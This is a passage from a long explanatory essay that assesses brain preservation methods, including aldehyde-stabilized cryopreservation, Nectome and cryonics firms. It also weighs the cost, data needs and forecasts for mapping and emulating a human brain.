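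5. They cool the brain to -130 °C, where it sets as a glass.

The fixed brain keeps its connections, the fine structure of its synapses and, according to Hayworth's reading of the literature, the relative positions of most proteins. It loses all electrical activity and the differences in ion concentration that drove it. The brain must still be cooled because glutaraldehyde doesn't bond some molecules, such as membrane fats, which would otherwise slowly drift.

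The Brain Preservation Foundation set up its prizes to challenge cryonics companies. Hayworth wrote in 2015 that in five years none had met the requirements, even with samples prepared under ideal laboratory conditions. ASC won the small-mammal prize in 2016 with a rabbit brain. The foundation's *Newly invented Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation procedure wins Brain Preservation Prize* quotes Hayworth as saying, "This is not your father's cryonics." The large-mammal prize, won with a pig brain in 2018, required that a whole brain's pattern of synaptic connections survive in a form that would last more than 100 years. This is a demanding standard for wiring, but it did not require evidence that the molecular details Hendricks describes had survived, let alone a memory.

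### Cryonics supporters and the worms that remembered

Alcor did not adopt the winning method, because it hopes to repair the original brain and glutaraldehyde would make that much harder. Merkle presented the choice as "better pictures, or better biological viability". He was confident that future nanotechnology could trace the fibres in a shrunken brain and revive people preserved by either method. He gave no evidence for this, and nobody has a machine that could test it.

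Alcor argued more carefully that a brain need not be perfectly preserved as long as someone could infer its original state from the damaged one, and that no rigorous study had shown cryonics to destroy the information irreversibly. A commenter in Ruzeil's thread answered that the burden of proof lies with those who claim it works. The best evidence at the time came from Alcor's work on dog brains, which no independent laboratory had repeated. A dog's brain weighs about 70 grams, compared with 1,300 or more for a human's, and is easier to cool evenly.

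Four supporters of cryonics replied to Hendricks in MIT Technology Review in October 2015. An extract in Fight Aging!'s *On Cryonics and Preserving the Mind* (2015) compares the treatment of cryonics to that of Ignaz Semmelweis, whom doctors ignored when he told them to wash their hands. The comparison is weak because Semmelweis had evidence from the death rates on his wards.

One of the four, Natasha Vita-More, had experimental evidence to cite. She and Daniel Barranco of the University of Seville trained *C. elegans* worms to respond to a smell, cooled them to a very low temperature, revived them and tested them again. *Memories emerge intact from cryogenic resurrection machine* (2015) reports that about a third of the worms survived slow freezing and almost all survived vitrification. Survivors of both methods remembered their training. Vita-More, who also worked with Alcor, called the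 result the first evidence that memory survives cryopreservation, according to *Memories can survive cryogenic preservation, study shows* (2015).

This is evidence against the view that memory needs the constant activity of a living brain, at least in worms. It doesn't show whether Hendricks or Hayworth is right, because vitrification may preserve a worm's receptors in place as well as its connections. The worms were alive and healthy when the experiment began, and they are about a millimetre long, so the chemicals could soak in from outside. A human brain gets its cryoprotectant through blood vessels, often after hours without circulation.

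Researchers have since had partial success with mammals. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdas and colleagues (2026) vitrified and rewarmed slices of mouse brain and whole mouse brains in place. Tissue from the hippocampus, a region needed for forming memories, briefly recovered its electrical activity. Its synapses could still undergo long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening that many neuroscientists regard as a basis of learning. Interviewed for Nautilus' *Can the Brain Survive Cryonic Sleep?*, one of the researchers stressed that they had recovered only slices and had not revived a whole brain. The results are encouraging for Alcor's approach, but they can't show whether the mouse's old memories were still there.

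There is less evidence from people. In 2026 Fahy and colleagues published electron microscope images from a man whose brain had been short of oxygen for two days before legal death and then went untreated for another three hours. *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, a review of the work, describes tissue that was severely shrunken but had no obvious ice damage and still had recognisable synapses. The team also rehydrated some samples but examined them only under a light microscope, so, according to the review, nobody can tell whether their wiring could still be traced.

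### Nectome

McIntyre later co-founded a company, Nectome, to develop ASC for people. In March 2018 MIT Technology Review reported that Nectome was taking refundable $10,000 deposits for a place on a waiting list. The company planned to connect terminally ill customers to the pump while they were still alive, as Hayworth had proposed a month earlier, and the procedure would kill them.

Hendricks told the magazine that it was arrogant to burden future generations with banks of brains. He had made the same objection to Merkle, and it would apply even if the method worked perfectly. Sten Linnarsson, a neuroscientist at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, said the company was based on a false proposition, and worried that MIT's involvement might encourage some people to kill themselves to donate their brains. Edward Boyden, an MIT professor, had a research agreement connected with the company.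 MIT ended it that April, saying neuroscientists did not yet know whether any method preserves all the biomolecules involved in memory, or whether anyone could ever recreate a person's consciousness.

MIT's objection is easier to defend than Linnarsson's, because he said it could not happen, while MIT said nobody knew. The survey six years later, in which answers clustered around two values, fits MIT's view. But not knowing is a serious enough objection for someone about to die by the procedure. A patient who was wrong about Nectome would have lost all their remaining life, rather than the weeks they may lose by being wrong about an ordinary experimental drug.

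By 2026 Nectome had changed its plan so that preservation follows a legal death. Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain* summarises the company's study of pigs, which tested a protocol meant to be compatible with physician-assisted death. *Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation* (2026) reports the main finding, that Aurelia Song, Anna LaVergne and Borys Wróbel had to start washing out the blood and fixing the brain within about 14 minutes of the heart stopping. After that, small blood vessels clog, and the fixative can't reach the tissue they supply. When the team met this limit, electron microscopy showed intact membranes and clear synapses, and they could trace neural fibres in three dimensions, according to Future Timeline (2026).

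In *Less Dead*, Nectome goes further, saying that its method preserves every synapse in enough detail that, according to current neuroscience, long-term memories survive. The results from pigs support the claim about structure, but the claim about memory is inferred from theories of how memory works. The survey suggests that perhaps half of neuroscientists would hesitate to accept that inference.

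### The 2015 forecast and the people already paying

In October 2015 the Brain Preservation Foundation wrote that it had "every reason to be hopeful" about validated and reliable protocols for human brains within a decade. It also expected validated models of how simple animals store long-term memories. Neither existed by October 2025. The foundation was right about animals, since its prize for preserving a pig brain was won in under three years, but the procedure requires an operating theatre with a pump ready, and most people don't die in those conditions.

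In *Aldehyde-based cryopreservation of whole brains*, a team took fixed human brains that had been removed after death, soaked them in gradually stronger cryoprotectant, and used CT scans to follow it inward. It took about ten months to spread evenly through a whole brain. When they froze tissue too early, electron microscopy of the white matter showed what looked like damage from ice crystals. In May 2026, Hoodline's *Portland Brain Freezing Startup Plots Leap From Pig to People* still described human use of Nectome's protocol as a plan.

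Brain preservation is already being sold, although it has not been validated. Sparks Brain Preservation's *Services* lists chemical fixation of a human brain at $45,000 from a non-profit, or $36,000 for long-term members, and describes signing up as "courageous and altruistic". Nectome can now make a fair case that it has met Hayworth's 2015 demand for evidence from animals, at least for planned deaths. But better fixation does not answer Hendricks's objection to selling revival. He had written to Hayworth that there is "an exploitable vulnerability" when people make decisions at the end of life.

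The pig study is bad news for customers who die unexpectedly. Sparks currently flies in technicians to perform the procedure at a local funeral home. If the 14-minute limit holds for people, a technician who is still on the plane when the customer's heart stops will arrive too late to get fixative to the whole brain through its blood vessels.

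## How far off is human brain emulation?

Miller guessed in 2015 that a wiring diagram of the human brain was centuries away, and uploading perhaps thousands or even millions of years away. Gary Marcus replied that Miller had described the brain's complexity fairly but ignored how fast technology improves, and that what matters is the ratio between the two. In a passage that Freethought Blogs quotes, Marcus wrote that two hundred years ago nobody knew what a genome was, let alone imagined sequencing one for a thousand dollars. He saw "a very good chance" of uploads "within a century or two at most", and wrote that there was no real argument to the contrary.

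Myers accepted that machines will count more and more parts, but he thought counting parts was different from understanding them. Biologists, for example, can read billions of letters of DNA cheaply, yet they are far from explaining in detail how those letters produce a cell. If Myers is right, falling costs are good evidence about when someone will map a human brain but poor evidence about when anyone could emulate one.

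Hayworth's dates of 2100 and 2200 aren't the same kind of forecast as Marcus's similar dates, because Hayworth left open how much neuroscientists will know by then. His comparison of emulation to a moon shot is also conditional on a society devoting large resources to the project for decades.

### Counting synapses

Miller's benchmark of 1,700 synapses came from a speck of mouse cortex that Narayanan Kasthuri and colleagues, Hayworth among them, reconstructed in 2015. A hundred billion times that number, Miller's minimum for the human brain, is 1.7 × 10^14. In April 2025 another team published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, in which software had detected 523 million synapses. The arithmetic is striking:

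523 million ÷ 1,700 ≈ 300,000

1.7 × 10^14 ÷ 523 million ≈ 300,000

Researchers increased the benchmark 300,000-fold in ten years and need to increase it by roughly the same factor again. At the same rate, they would finish around 2035.

That date is doubtful because Miller's benchmark was a low starting point. The worm's wiring diagram, from 1986, has about 6,200 synapses. Measured from the worm, the record grew about 84,000-fold in 39 years, and the same calculation gives a human map around 2069. Assuming no improvement at all gives an absurdly late date. The cubic millimetre took more than 150 scientists over seven years, according to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*. A human brain has at least a million cubic millimetres, so the same team working at the same pace would need seven million years.

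The two counts also differ in quality. Kasthuri's team traced its speck exhaustively, whereas nobody has checked most of the 523 million synapses. Detecting a synapse is easier than identifying which two neurons it joins, because that requires following both fibres back to their cells, and many fibres extend beyond the block. By the stricter standard of proofreading throughout, the largest brain completed is a fruit fly's, with about 50 million synapses. A human brain has more than three million times as many.

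The largest human sample at this resolution is also about a cubic millimetre. Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, call it one-millionth of a brain and write that human connectomics "is clearly just beginning".

### The bill

Estimating the cost of the work is a better test of Miller's guess than extrapolating from two points. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm diagram cost $16,500 per neuron, and that recent projects on zebrafish larvae cost about $100 per neuron. A three-page summary of their work, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), projects a fall towards $1 by 2030. The table gives the total cost for a mouse and a human at both prices. The other figures come from the web version of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

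| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Map at $100 per neuron | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| Map at $1 per neuron | $70 million | $86 billion |
| Image data | 0.5 exabytes | 1,000–1,400 exabytes |
| Memory to run a model | 1–2 terabytes | 1,000–3,000 terabytes |
| Operations per second | 5–10 × 10^15 | about 10^19 |

Nobody is going to pay $8.6 trillion, but a few governments could afford $86 billion. But both human figures are probably too low, because the $100 price is for a neuron in a fish larva. The report's figures for brain volume imply that each human neuron comes with roughly 15 to 20 times as much tissue to slice, image and trace. If cost is proportional to tissue, a human neuron would cost closer to $1,500 or $2,000 today, and the whole brain over $100 trillion.

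*A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) estimates that a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion to $21 billion with electron microscopy, and that proofreading would account for more than 95% of that. A person has to check the tracing software's work against the images because the software sometimes splits one neuron into two or merges two into one.

Storage is another problem. Payne estimated that keeping the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, and a human brain would produce at least 2,000 times as much data. He proposes processing the images as they arrive and keeping only a compressed version. That makes sense for a wiring diagram, but it is awkward for Hayworth's structural map, because slicing destroys the brain and nobody could go back for a detail that the software had thrown away.

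Computing is less of an obstacle. The Allen Institute, a Seattle research organisation that employs one of the report's authors, wrote in May 2026 that emulating a human brain would take something like an entire data centre. The foundation's 2015 appeal to exponential gains in computing has held up well in that respect. But the memory estimate of 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes suggests a simple model of each synapse. Spread over 1.7 × 10^14 synapses, it allows between 6 and 18 bytes each, enough for one to four ordinary numbers. The depletion model of short-term plasticity, which uses four (A, U, R and τ), would just fit, but an inventory of the thousand proteins in each synapse would not. If Miller is right that an emulation needs that inventory, the estimate is far too small.

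### Mouse brains and AI

The next big target is a whole mouse brain. The New York Times (2025) reported that mapping it would take decades or centuries with current methods, and that researchers hope to find enough new tricks to finish in a decade. Forrest Collman, who worked on the cubic millimetre, was optimistic about the mouse but said of the human brain, "We are not going there anytime soon." According to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, researchers estimate that the mouse will take another 10 to 15 years. Payne, whose non-profit E11 Bio is developing a cheaper method, predicted in December 2024 that it could be done in five years, at a hundredth of the cost.

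Payne's method makes each neuron produce its own combination of protein tags, so neighbouring neurons show up in different colours and software confuses them less often. It is the cheapest way to map a mouse brain and might transform work on mice. But neurons have to be genetically engineered and make the tags while they are alive, so the method can't be used on a brain already in storage. It may therefore be no use to people who have been paying for preservation.

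AI that works on ordinary electron microscope images would help with preserved brains too. *Probe-EM* (2026) reports a tracing method that cuts manual proofreading time by 33.4%. That is useful, but a hundredfold saving would take about eleven successive improvements of that size. Researchers have also begun to test general-purpose AI models as proofreaders. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (2026), they showed the models slices with two coloured segments and asked whether both belonged to the same neuron. The correct answers came from the edit histories of expert proofreaders.

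AI could quite possibly make proofreading free soon, since the task consists of judging images and there are plenty of expert decisions to learn from. Someone would still have to cut and image the tissue. Payne's figures include $300 million for imaging a mouse brain. A human brain has more than 2,000 times the volume, so imaging one at the same rate would cost over $600 billion. Payne expects light microscopes to do the job for a tenth of the price, which would be about $60 billion. Miller's estimate of "centuries" looks about right unless someone is willing to spend that much, in which case it looks too pessimistic.

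Nobody is currently trying to map the complete wiring of a human brain. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* describes a programme that aims for a complete wiring diagram of the mouse brain, but only a lower-resolution one of the human brain. One of its projects covers 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, or about 2% of the whole, according to the Allen Institute's *Projects launch to map brain connections in mouse and macaque*. Congress cut the initiative's funding by 40% in 2024 and by another 20% in March 2025, The New York Times reported.

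Some of the people best placed to map bigger brains have other plans. Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million images behind the 2024 fly connectome, called a mouse connectome "totally doable". But The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that he now wants to run smaller, comparative projects for researchers who lack the equipment, instead of looking for another "Mount Everest".

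### The lag in recording and chemistry

Even with a complete human wiring diagram, Miller's objection that synaptic strengths keep changing would stand. To find out how a synapse changes, researchers have to watch it working or measure the molecules that control it, and both kinds of measurement are far less advanced than mapping the wiring.

Zanichelli and colleagues write that nobody has recorded a whole brain, neuron by neuron, in any animal. The closest attempts cover about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain and half of the worm's neurons. Researchers usually film a glow that brightens when a neuron is active, at 1 to 30 frames per second. Even at 30 frames per second, each frame lasts 33 milliseconds. Three signals sent 10 milliseconds apart, which are enough to tell a high-release synapse from a low-release one, would fit within a single frame.

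In mice, researchers can film about a million neurons of the cortex at once. According to the report's summary, data collection has grown roughly fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, it would take about 70 years to get from a million neurons to the 86 billion in a human brain. The full report gives a faster rate for recording, about a hundredfold since 2008, which would shorten this to around 40 years. Both estimates are too optimistic for humans, because filming neurons this way involves opening the skull and making the cells produce a glowing protein. Zanichelli and colleagues expect single-cell recording in large brains to remain limited "for the foreseeable future".

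Most wiring diagrams also contain very little information about molecules. Payne's method can distinguish over 20 labels in the same piece of tissue, but it uses many of them to tag neurons. The synapse Miller describes has over 1,000 kinds of protein. An emulation may not need most of them, but nobody yet knows which ones it can leave out.

Jain and Lichtman agree with Miller that structure alone is not enough, but hope that AI will supply what is missing. They propose training models on tissue that researchers have both recorded and mapped, so that the models learn to estimate a synapse's strength or a neuron's excitability from its appearance. The mouse cubic millimetre provides such data, since the team filmed its neurons while the mouse watched videos. This proposal is the most promising answer to Miller so far, because it would turn Hayworth's decades of side experiments into a training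 set. But it only works if these properties can be inferred from appearance, and recordings at 30 frames per second are a poor source of training data on changes that take 10 milliseconds.

A Stanford initiative is starting from recordings instead. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and reports doubts about whether the plan is feasible or useful. A model that learns only to reproduce recorded activity would be a simulation, and it could not help someone whose brain is already in storage.

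### The foundation's forecasts and the Human Brain Project

In 2015, the Brain Preservation Foundation made two ten-year forecasts, one for reliable preservation of human brains and one for validated models of long-term memory in simple animals. Neither had come true when they expired in October 2025. In June 2025, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues concluded that the precise physical basis of memory was still unresolved. The foundation's campaign now runs a journal club with Carboncopies on the challenge of decoding a memory from a static map of a brain. Miller's guesses have no deadline within the lifetime of anyone now alive, so nobody today can check them in the same way.

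The foundation was also encouraged by the funding for emulation, and pointed to the Human Brain Project, a ten-year, billion-euro European effort to simulate rodent and human brains. But Mineault (2026), in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, recounts that the project's founder, Henry Markram, lost the leadership that same year after other neuroscientists revolted. The project then turned partly to building databases and software for the field. In 2009, Markram had told a TED audience that if his earlier Blue Brain Project succeeded, he would send them a hologram of an emulated brain in ten years.

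Mineault thinks the deeper mistake was building enormous simulations when the tools to measure the details did not exist and there was no plan to develop them. When the journal eLife eventually reviewed a paper from the collaboration, the reviewers called its results solid but thought a much smaller part of the model could probably have produced them.

Marcus had anticipated this in the afterword to a 2014 book. He and the neuroscientist Christof Koch imagined a visitor from 2064 who recalled that the simulations had proved inaccurate and that the field had lost public support as a result. So Marcus could doubt a particular project while trusting the long-run trend. The foundation, by contrast, had treated large budgets as evidence of progress.

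### Current forecasts

The Allen Institute's estimate, the most optimistic recent one from a mainstream institution, is that human brain emulation is "likely a few decades away" and that full emulations of the zebrafish larva and the fruit fly are three to eight years away. These figures accompany the work of Zanichelli and colleagues, who set a low bar for what counts as an emulation. A minimal emulation must cover nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate wiring diagram, distinguish cell types and run at the speed of neural signals, but it can treat each neuron as a single point and need not be accurate. Their report leaves out the preservation of personality, and a human brain model could meet their definition without resembling any particular person. Philip Shiu, one of the five authors, owns shares in Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly.

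Neuroscientists in general expect a longer wait. In the 2024 survey on memory, the median respondent expected emulation of the worm around 2045, the mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125. Those dates are 20, 40 and 100 years from the paper's publication, and such round numbers suggest that people were guessing. The dates also conflict with the Allen Institute's. A fly has over 400 times as many neurons as the worm, yet the institute expects a fly emulation at least a decade before the median respondent expects a worm emulation. The two groups probably mean different things by "emulation". Jeffrey Brown, who builds AI agents for brain mapping at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that scientists have no consensus on what "good enough" would mean.

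Dobromir Rahnev, who studies perception at Georgia Tech, fully expects mind uploading to happen one day. Slashdot's *Uploading the Human Mind Could One Day Become a Reality, Predicts Neuroscientist* reproduces his 2025 article, in which he writes that he would be "shocked" if it worked within 100 years, but that it might work in 200. He thinks a complete map of the human brain may be possible in a few decades, which is far more hopeful than Miller's view. But he agrees with Miller that the map would leave most of the work undone, since each neuron constantly adjusts how it functions.

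All these estimates except the Allen Institute's predate the AI models of 2026. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), a fly study from October, used three of Anthropic's Claude models to write some of its code, make figures and edit the text. It doesn't report how much time this saved. AI could plausibly bring the forecast dates forward by decades if the main delay lies in tracing neurons, writing software or finding patterns in existing data. It will help less where the data haven't been collected yet, and the summary of the *State of Brain Emulation* report names this lack of data as the main barrier.
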